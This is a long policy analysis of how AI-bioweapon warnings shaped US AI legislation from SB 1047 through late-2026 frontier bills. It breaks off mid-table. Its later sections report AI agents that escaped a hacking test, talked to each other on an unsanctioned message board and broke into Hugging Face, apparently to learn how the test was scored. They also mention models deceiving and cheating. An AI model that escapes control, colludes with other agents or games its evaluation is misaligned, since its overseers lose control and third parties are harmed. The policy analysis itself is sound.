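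A respected legislator's opposition to SB 1047 comes close to the strongest kind of evidence that contested claims cost safety advocates credibility. The bill covered serious crimes by unsupervised AI systems as well as weapons, but she opposed all of it, partly because the evidence about weapons was thin. She was right about the evidence available that summer.

For the same reason, better studies would not have persuaded Lofgren in 2024. A large, careful trial of the models then available might well have confirmed her view. Advocates could have said more plainly that they were worried about later models, which were the bill's main target. But Lofgren also objected to rules that relied on tests nobody had yet standardised, and that objection would have applied even more strongly to a bill about loss of control alone.

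Her priorities also predated the bioweapon studies. In a letter to the speaker of California's Assembly, which House Science Committee Democrats also published, the signatories cited their work on a 2020 AI law that they said had focused on how AI systems affect society. They therefore already had reason to put discrimination ahead of catastrophe.

Wiener replied within days in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), disputing several of Lofgren's claims and arguing that safety and innovation were complementary. He told KQED that the bill only required labs to run tests they had already publicly promised. He later told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms the bill covered, and that making it easier to build a chemical weapon was "not science fiction at all". He was right about the attackers' intentions, but Lofgren had asked how much the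 models would help them.

Most of the campaign against the bill was about other things. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* describes opposition letters organised by the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each signed by more than a hundred start-ups. Some opponents said California should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Others said criminal law already banned making weapons of mass destruction, an argument that accepts the danger and disputes only the need for a new law. Investors and start-ups had money at stake and would very probably have fought the bill anyway.

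Governor Gavin Newsom's veto gives only limited support to the charge that contested claims cost safety advocates credibility. In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He objected that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

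Newsom's complaint about large models implies that the danger might be wider than the bill assumed. His complaint about empirical analysis is closer to Lofgren's, but he wanted a study of where AI was heading as well as what it could already do. His veto message also can't show how much industry pressure influenced him, since a governor would be unlikely to list that among his reasons. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren repeated that any framework should rest on empirical data and added that the federal government should handle the issue.

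Newsom then asked experts for the missing analysis. Wiener's press release for SB 53 quotes their finding that evidence for both loss of control and CBRN risks from novices had grown even since their March 2025 draft report. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If poor evidence did damage the first bill, the damage lasted about a year. However, SB 53 required much less of companies, so we can't tell from its passage how much the newer evidence mattered.

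### Doubts in Washington and the change of president

In 2024 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helped lead the House task force on AI, said that he needed a specific threat before legislating. His remark may support the tactical case for starting with weapons as much as it supports the critics, who could take it as a sign that the bioweapon warnings had failed to persuade him. Weapons were among the most specific threats that advocates had to offer, and a legislator who found them too vague would probably have found loss of control even vaguer.

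President Trump's January 2025 revocation of Biden's order did far more damage to AI safety policy than any legislator's doubts. Doubt about bioweapons risk probably didn't drive that decision, because his officials kept biosecurity and chemical weapons in CAISI's mission. Ball, the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that the plan treated biosecurity as one of the areas where government should act early.

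The administration's record on biodefence was less consistent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that staff cuts early in Trump's second term had depleted the government's expertise. By August 2026 the White House was trying to strengthen its defences again. A former White House expert told the newspaper that officials had "kneecapped themselves" and would struggle to make lasting policy. The cuts suggest that biodefence was not a priority in 2025, but they do not show that officials had examined and rejected the evidence about AI.

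David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, repeatedly attacked effective altruists, even though safety advocates are probably the least left-wing and most pro-technology of his opponents. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, blames the hostility of the technology investors and executives around Trump towards safety advocates on old feuds within Silicon Valley, but also on "genuine mistakes, overreaches and hasty political alignments" by the advocates themselves. Overstated bioweapon claims could count as overreach, but so could support for strict laws or a close association with the Biden administration. Critics who post angrily about "doomers" rarely specify which of these they object to.

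### What had changed by 2026

Many of the contested claims, including Amodei's to the Senate, were forecasts, so it was unfair to call them false just because GPT-4 had failed to help anyone. Later results came closer to what they predicted, at least on written tests. Even in 2026, Transformer judged that the most serious warnings rested on limited evidence and that "smart people still can't agree" how much to worry.

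Ball is a useful test of whether critics changed their minds, because he set out his reasons both before and after.

| | Early 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of AI for bioweapons | Speculative; models probably add little to the internet | A real danger |
| What AI companies should do | Meet standards for particular uses, such as medicine | Also monitor use and alert the police quickly |
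| Other defences | Screening of genetic material, customer checks, export controls | Screening and customer checks, plus disease surveillance and rapid vaccine production |
| Californian bill | Opposed SB 1047 | Supported SB 53 |

In Wiblin's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball calls the use of AI for bioweapon research "a real threat model, obviously". He mocks the idea that legal liability for terrorists is enough protection, since nobody could expect compensation from Al-Qaeda after a pandemic. Yet he puts low odds on an AI system turning against humanity. At least one influential critic therefore accepted the weapons danger without accepting the case about loss of control.

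Ball attributed much of his change of mind about regulation to OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering. Its release, within about a month of the last amendments to SB 1047, led him to expect faster progress in AI than he had assumed. He also credited conversations with the bill's supporters and the more modest design of SB 53. He did not mention a new bioweapon trial as a reason. He had never been sure that the early warnings were wrong, and by the end of the debate over SB 1047 he thought there was a plausible case for the bill.

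He remained opposed to licensing. In June 2026 he argued, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that Trump's new executive order on AI had created a nominally voluntary system that was licensing in practice, and that nobody knew what a company had to do to pass. That month, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he announced that he would build a policy team at OpenAI. The move is relevant when weighing his later views, as Karnofsky's move to Anthropic is when weighing what he has said since.

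Support for regulation had grown by then. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a Transformer newsletter from June 2026, Hashim thought a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan might be worth passing, but expected Washington's dysfunction to stop it. After the November elections, Londono (2026) observed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the new Congress had an appetite for strict AI rules. Londono, who opposes heavy regulation, added that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

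Most of the national security experts in the September survey that Axios reported took the weapons claim seriously. But the survey did not measure whether they trusted safety advocates more, and experts can come to believe a warning while still resenting how it was first made.

Supporters of open models had not given up either. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes technology leaders bringing rival plans to Washington that summer. They disagreed over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. The article also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their own models.

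Such incidents make it very hard to separate the effect of the bioweapon claims from everything else. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns, notably signs of deception and cheating, had been "only theoretical until this year". A legislator who came to support regulation in 2026 might have been reassured about the early weapons warnings, alarmed by AI agents, or worried about something else. There is also no record of the bills that legislators might have supported in 2024 if advocates had been more careful in 2023.

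## What did the focus crowd out?

Some of the strongest critics of the early focus on weapons also fear catastrophe. Advocates who see loss of control as the central danger say years of talk about misuse left lawmakers unaware of that danger. Some biosecurity specialists say AI drew effort away from older defences against pandemics. Others say it focused attention on one kind of attacker, a novice who makes a virus alone. Attention did shift in some of these ways, but there is much less evidence that anyone lost money, staff or laws as a result. American biodefence lost some of all three in 2025, but a change of government explains those losses better than the debate about AI does.

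### The case for talking about loss of control directly

In the summer of 2026, an advocate who runs a think tank and briefs officials in Europe described persuasion as a series of stages, the first of which is having had a conversation about the danger. The senior policymakers the advocate met with had typically not reached that stage. Neither had at least a third of the policymakers the advocate had met at international forums. Most had never discussed the danger with anyone, rather than having considered and dismissed it.

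Congress had got a little further. By a count that advocates cite, 40 sitting members, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), up from a handful in early 2023. One advocate put these discussions at the two lowest stages and counted only about three members who had gone much further, citing bills introduced by Hawley, Blumenthal and Senator Bernie Sanders. The total was supposedly doubling every five and a half months. That looks too fast, because going from, say, four members to 40 in three and a half years means doubling about once a year.

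The number of members discussing loss of control grew about tenfold in the same years that officials talked most about weapons, so this count does not show that weapons crowded it out. The number might have grown faster if weapons had not competed for attention, or more slowly if advocates had started with loss of control, which sounded like science fiction.

In many of these settings, officials also spent more time on other AI issues than on weapons. The advocate complained that most decision-makers were busy with bias and deepfakes, and that child safety had been the leading AI concern at a recent G7 meeting. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance, about 7% raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or a permanent loss of human power. The clearest case of officials addressing weapons but not loss of control is a G7 ministers'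 declaration that included cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. But the omission could equally show that misuse was the only catastrophic risk the ministers were ready to recognize.

Advocates caused some of the silence themselves. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for red lines on AI, sent an international consultation a joint text that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. They worried that an official who disagreed about one risk would disregard the whole text. The think tank whose head made the complaint had removed the page about risks from its own website. Connor Leahy, another campaigner, objected in October 2025 that an update to the *International AI Safety Report* did not discuss superintelligence or loss of control at all. MIRI had asked for the same directness when it commented on the Romney framework in 2024. Groups that won't name any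 danger in public have reasons that go well beyond a preference for talking about bioweapons.

The campaign group ControlAI does the opposite and asks legislators to sign a public statement about superintelligence. In Canada, a single ControlAI campaigner got members of Parliament from several parties to sign it, and parliamentary hearings followed. This is good evidence that blunt warnings can work now, but weaker evidence that they would have worked in 2023, when models could do much less on their own and legislators had less reason to believe the warnings.

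Defenders of the early focus reply that misuse was the risk officials would listen to. Ted Lieu's request for a specific threat before he would legislate supports them. So does Dean Ball's observation after a 2026 summit in Delhi that people in international policy circles found talk of very powerful AI slightly impolite because they heard it as an American preoccupation. Some opinion research also suggests that people come to worry about AI through things they already care about, such as jobs or mental health.

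Concern about misuse does not always lead to concern about loss of control. When the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos alarmed governments in spring 2026, the advocate found that ministers' staff took cyberattacks more seriously but did not extend that concern to loss of control. Some asked whether it was all hype. An official who has learned to see a model as a tool for criminals has good reason to regulate access to it, but no particular reason to ask what it might do unprompted.

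The shortage of advocates probably matters more than which danger they chose as their example. American groups working on AI governance employ about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, by one estimate. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. With so few advocates and so little access, most officials would have remained ignorant of loss of control whichever danger advocates had put first. Funding for work on loss of control also did not fall as weapons testing grew, since UK AISI expanded its research on both.

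### How experts and officials rank the dangers

If experts thought loss of control far more dangerous than weapons, policymakers' choice to address weapons first would look like a mistake. Saeri and colleagues allow a rough check, because their experts scored both risks on one scale in autumn 2025. The experts estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, once assuming that nobody added precautions and once assuming that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts.

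| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | Chance with practical precautions | Share of experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% | Not among the five most chosen |

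More experts named weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern than anything else, but on likelihood the category led AI pursuing its own goals by only about four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for weapons alone runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, so the gap may not be meaningful. A government that followed these experts would work on both dangers, without putting off loss of control or treating weapons as a minor issue.

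We can't tell from these figures how bioweapons compare with loss of control. The weapons category combines CBRN weapons with hacking and autonomous weapons, so an expert worried only about hacking would have raised its score. Experts also estimated likelihood only for risks they knew about, so the 84 with expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and the 125 with expertise in AI pursuing its own goals were different, though overlapping, groups. Each may have been especially worried about its own subject. The experts as a whole gave high estimates, with all 24 risks getting at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions. Their ranking also followed two years of headlines about AI and bioweapons, so it is not independent evidence that the headlines were right.

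Official documents vary more than the experts' scores do. The Bletchley Declaration, Biden's executive order and the EU's Code of Practice all cover both weapons and loss of control, while the Romney framework and the mission that Lutnick gave CAISI leave out loss of control. The documents from 2023, when talk of weapons was at its height, included loss of control, which suggests that such talk does not reliably crowd it out. The omissions came later, from particular senators and a particular administration.

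### A lone novice with a virus

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a small sealed container to a White House office building to brief officials. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and Casagrande said that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) credits the demonstration with sending officials a powerful message. The story does not establish what Casagrande could have found without the chatbot, and neither do the studies of that year.

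Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist, are glad that companies worry about pandemics. But they object that the field has become "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and pays much less attention to states, terrorist groups and other weapons. Making a nerve agent such as sarin involves different steps from making a virus, so a model that fails a virology test might still help with chemistry. They want separate tests for chemical weapons, for explosives and for biological agents that do not spread from person to person. Such weapons could kill many people without threatening civilisation. Someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack may also be practising for a biological one, so a company that watches only for pandemics could miss an early warning.

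Hersman and Nelson also explain why companies would find it hard to fix this alone. Companies lack the classified intelligence that shows which groups are trying to make what. Governments have that intelligence but cannot see how suspicious customers behave on a company's service. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which staff with security clearance work with both kinds of information.

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made a related argument to 80,000 Hours in 2026. He thinks AI most helps people and groups with intermediate skill. A complete beginner will probably fail even with good advice, while the Soviet programme of the 1980s could already produce pandemic viruses without any. Skilled individuals and moderately capable groups need advice and are able to use it. He compares this with programming,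 where AI tools have helped software engineers more than people who have never written code.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, a trained biologist's from 30% to 50% and an expert state team's from 95% to 97%. A trial that recruited only novices would record a rise of one percentage point and miss the twenty-point rise among biologists. But there are many more novices. If there were a million novices and 10,000 biologists, AI would add 10,000 novices who could succeed and 2,000 biologists. Whether novices deserve the most attention therefore depends on how many people in each group would try, which no trial of an AI model can measure.

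Moulange suspects that companies settled on novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful, which makes trials easier to run. He still thinks it valuable that the industry agreed on any threshold. As evidence for his view, he cites Anthropic's tests with people at doctoral level, in which those using Claude Opus 4.5 came close to the level of help that the company had set as a warning, though he concedes that such samples are small. The trial by Zhang and colleagues complicates his argument, because novices there made very large gains on written problems, but Active Site's laboratory trial is more consistent with it.

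The published research is skewed as these critics say. The best-known trials all concern biology, and most recruited students or novices. A virology test would not have revealed the radiological uplift that Amazon's trial confirmed. Companies and governments may have run tests on chemical weapons and explosives that they consider too sensitive to publish, so the gap in testing is probably smaller than it appears from the published research.

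The toxin research that Anthropic found on its own service is the clearest case of the early focus leaving a gap in protection, because filters built to stop novices mostly let state-backed researchers through. This gap may also be the easiest to close, since the company's current policy has a separate threshold for expert teams and its next filters can cover more.

State programmes are harder to stop. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that he was "deeply, deeply worried" about AI helping them, and pointed out that the US State Department's yearly assessment of North Korea's biological weapons work has been getting longer. Refusals and customer checks will not stop a government that can steal a model or train its own. Policy aimed at terrorists therefore has limited value against the actors with the most resources, and countering them depends more on diplomacy and intelligence.

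### DNA screening was older than the AI debate

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA online. Screening means the supplier checks whether the requested sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Biosecurity specialists have wanted firm screening rules since long before chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. Progress on screening mostly sped up once AI became the fashionable worry, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI had drawn effort away from it.

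| Date | What happened | AI's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | DNA companies form a consortium for voluntary screening; the US government issues voluntary guidance | None |
| October 2023 | President Biden calls for a screening framework | The call is part of his executive order on AI |
| April 2024 | The White House makes screening a condition of federal money for life sciences | The framework carries out the AI order |
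| May 2025 | President Trump orders agencies to revise or replace the framework | Little; his order is about the safety of biological research |
| June 2026 | Heads of AI companies and biosecurity experts ask Congress for a law | They give progress in AI as the reason for urgency |
| November 2026 | The White House issues a stricter policy | Officials had listed screening in their AI plan |

The forum post *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* traces the 2024 framework to Biden's AI order. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that anyone with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened orders. Screening guidance had been voluntary for more than a decade, and concern about AI helped to make screening a condition of federal funding.

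The link to AI may have made screening politically fragile, since President Trump revoked the AI order on his first day in office, but the framework outlived that revocation. The May 2025 order, which concerned the safety of biological research in general, suspended it. The replacement was due that August and arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The delay was a real loss, because it left the United States with only an old policy that officials had disowned.

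The new policy is stronger than the one it replaced. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a Washington security non-profit, it works like this:

- People with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
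- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

It takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, and NIST has to do its part only if it receives funding. In a Chinese news report, 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST's funding will arrive in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules apply to newly made machines, not to the many already in laboratories.

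Only Congress can cover everyone else, and it has not yet done so. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would require screening by every company selling to American customers. NTI wants legislators to combine the bipartisan Senate and House bills into one law in early 2027.

Concern about AI has brought synthesis screening some powerful supporters. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation published an open letter it had helped to organise, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, as did DNA manufacturers and veteran biosecurity officials. So did Dean Ball and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for doubting grand claims about AI. The signatories call the evidence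 on present-day risk "genuinely mixed" and insist that the case for screening does not depend on any view of AI. That argument is more careful than the one advocates made in 2023, and it drew support from people who had fought one another over SB 1047.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, credits the momentum behind screening to AI, but also to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support and biosecurity incidents. Screening might have advanced without chatbots, though the heads of the largest AI companies probably wouldn't have asked for it.

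Edward You, who worked on the 2010 guidance for the FBI, thinks the problem began earlier. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that officials needed to know what people were ordering and why. They did much more about the first question because they had biologists but too few people who understood customers and logistics. He also complains that people discuss AI as a threat to biosecurity far more than as a way to improve it. But the neglect of intent began thirteen years before Biden's AI order, so AI can't have caused it.

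### What happened to biodefence staff

By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, former officials told The Washington Post. After Trump returned, the team shrank, and at times nobody in the White House worked only on the subject. Those filling in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in biology. The administration emptied the White House's pandemic office, then revived it when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. It also closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and broke up teams working on biological threats at two other agencies.

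Funding fell less sharply. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biodefence spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in 2025, and that the administration had proposed further cuts.

These losses were real, but their timing does not fit the idea that AI crowded out biodefence. Warnings about AI and bioweapons had the most influence in 2023 and 2024, when the White House team and its budgets were at or near their largest. Much of that growth was due to the pandemic, not to concern about AI. The decline began under a president who was cutting public health and science generally and who at first wanted to remove obstacles to AI. The former officials blamed cuts and reorganisations, and none is reported as saying that colleagues had left biodefence to work on AI.

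Fear of AI then helped bring back some of the attention. By August 2026 OpenAI had briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks and was offering officials a special version of its model for biodefence. A White House official told the Post that the administration was strengthening a Biden policy it considered inadequate. But briefings do not replace lost experts. A government with few biologists of its own has to rely more on what AI companies tell it about their own products, which weakens it as a regulator.

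### Accidents and hospitals

There is a stronger case that laboratory safety has been neglected. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* notes that assessments of AI and biology have mostly focused on deliberate misuse, although laboratory accidents are frequent and well documented. AI may make accidents more common by letting more people attempt more ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with no safety staff. A filter for malicious requests would not help with a well-meaning researcher who lacks the skill to do an experiment safely.

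This gap in AI research does not show that laboratory safety lost support elsewhere. In July 2026, the White House issued a new policy on high-risk biological research, which also tells officials to watch for dangers from AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory was the main reason for the policy. Some scientists find it vague and fear that it will obstruct useful work.

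Gronvall told *Science*, whose coverage 王 summarises, that screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and that governments should put more into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. This is a strong argument for spending more on public health, but it counts against the focus on AI only if the two draw on the same budget. The recent cuts came from decisions about health and science spending in which AI played no visible part.

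GovAI's proposals would use the interest in AI to improve ordinary laboratory safety. Laboratories would need a biosafety certificate to use models with the riskiest biological abilities, and they would report accidents and near misses involving AI to a central register. A laboratory that had put off better training or containment would have to pay for those improvements before it could use the models.

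## What brought autonomy risks to the top of the agenda in 2026?

Hacking and misbehaving AI agents, not biology, pushed autonomy risks up the American agenda in 2026. Members of Congress wrote bills quickly, partly because they could copy a Californian definition that already listed escape from human control alongside weapons. This gives the stepping-stone claim only some support, because California had covered both dangers from the start. The most ambitious new proposal, a power to limit how fast AI improves, has no precedent in AI rules about weapons. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio argued that the government still had no reliable way to tell when a model had become dangerous in biology.

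### From Mythos to Hugging Face

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, financial networks and hospitals. It first gave access to selected companies and government agencies so that they could repair their systems. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the American debate to that announcement. The shift was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI.

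President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine new models before the companies share them with other trusted partners. The order leaves a classified test of cyber abilities to determine which models it covers, so a model that was very good at virology but poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks that the order gives to federal agencies, and none of them concerns biology.

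Later that month Anthropic released a model called Fable to the public. Officials feared that users would get around its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recounts that the Commerce Department, using its powers over exports, reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic withdrew it worldwide instead. The department has since lifted the restrictions but can reimpose them.

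Until then, officials had worried about misuse, seeing Mythos and Fable as tools for hostile hackers. A ban on foreign users would do nothing about a model that misbehaved on its own.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. No criminal or foreign government had directed them, so the incident was a failure of control as well as a cyberattack.

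On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner presented the bill as a response to the OpenAI break-in. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the break-in as an "unprecedented" cyber incident.

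Lieu's case is useful evidence because he said in 2024 that he needed a specific threat before legislating. By then, advocates had been pointing him to bioweapons for at least a year. Two years later, he justified his bill by citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, an article on his website. He may also have become more worried about biology in the meantime, but he didn't use that danger to justify the bill.

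### What campaigners and legislators cited

On 16 September, twenty organisations and several individuals wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding safety standards. Their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) cites "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and accounts from whistleblowers. It refers to models that escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and calls the risks catastrophic and "plausibly existential". It does not mention biology, chemistry or weapons of any kind.

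The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which two years earlier had published Chaudhry and Klein's case for compulsory testing, an argument based on the threat of chemical and biological weapons. They also included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups that do not specialise in AI catastrophe. The letter is better evidence of what advocates thought would persuade senators than of what did, but it shows that they no longer felt they had to mention terrorists to make the danger sound real.

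Legislators who went on to write the strongest bills gave similar reasons. Three days before the letter, California Senator Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, pointed to developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and said he had been hearing about an existential threat to humanity for years. In November, Representative Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and complained of companies whose models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". None of the three mentioned biological or chemical weapons in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

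Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, is the main exception. In September he was negotiating a separate bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Cruz wrote on X that the three were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The terms under discussion were much broader. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps.

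Cruz's wording suggests that citing weapons risks was still politically useful. A Republican who is wary of regulation can more easily defend a new federal power as protection against a nuclear or biological attack than as protection against software that escapes human control. He may instead have thought weapons were the greater danger. The negotiators reportedly disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should hold, not about which catastrophe to prevent.

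### A Californian definition goes to Congress

Congress already had much of the text it needed. In early June, House members circulated a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft would establish CAISI in statute, give it its own funding and make it the federal government's technical authority on frontier AI. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. A LessWrong post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, notes that this took only seven weeks, which is fast for Congress on any subject.

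The dates matter for the stepping-stone claim. The core of the FRONTIER Act came from a draft that was public in early June, so the Hugging Face break-in cannot have prompted most of it. Mythos could have prompted it, and Bullock includes Trahan among the people whose views Mythos changed. But a drafter worried about a model that helps hackers would have no particular reason to write about models that evade control.

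Autonomy risks rose to the top of the agenda because of California's SB 53. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats almost word for word SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces. Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had been showing to lawmakers before Politico published it in October, also resembles SB 53. The table gives all three definitions, with Anthropic's taken from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

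| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | Help with a CBRN or cyber weapon that is not otherwise publicly available | Creation or release of a biological weapon |
| What the model does itself | Unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; evading control | The same | Evading its developer's controls; cyberattacks |
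| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Main use of the definition | Published safety frameworks and reports to the state | Frameworks, reports, outside verification and emergency orders | Deciding when the government may block a model |

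This kind of list has become standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds that American frontier AI bills all cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and crimes committed with little human oversight, and that most add loss of control. The House drafters chose a broader list than the Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, under which the Commerce Secretary would have recommended changes to the definition of a covered model based on CBRN and cyber risks alone. The Senate bill would have covered a model as good at hacking as Mythos, but it would have given officials no separate reason to ask whether a model stayed under control.

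The copied text also includes SB 53's single-incident requirement, so if an escaped agent did moderate damage to several companies, the same argument would arise in a federal court as in a California court.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts both loss of control and the removal of model weights as critical safety incidents, without requiring an injury. Under that rule, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which California decided fell below its own threshold.

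Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, so a report alone would not have stopped the model. The same minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion applied. A break-in that injured nobody and did modest damage would justify a suspension only if the Secretary could show that something much worse was imminent. The Secretary could act on a preliminary finding for 45 days, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A longer order required a written finding and expired after 90 days, and the government would have to justify it at a hearing. The government could not use any other federal power on the same grounds, which would have made it harder to repeat the 90-minute ultimatum that Anthropic received in June.

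The July FRONTIER Act kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order but dropped the lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. A small specialised model that designs viruses would therefore fall entirely outside the act, even though the act's definition of catastrophe begins with CBRN weapons.

### Three bills in December

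By the first week of December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI: a revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Schiff's MONITOR Act, launched on 3 December (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who tests the models and what a company must prove.

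| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
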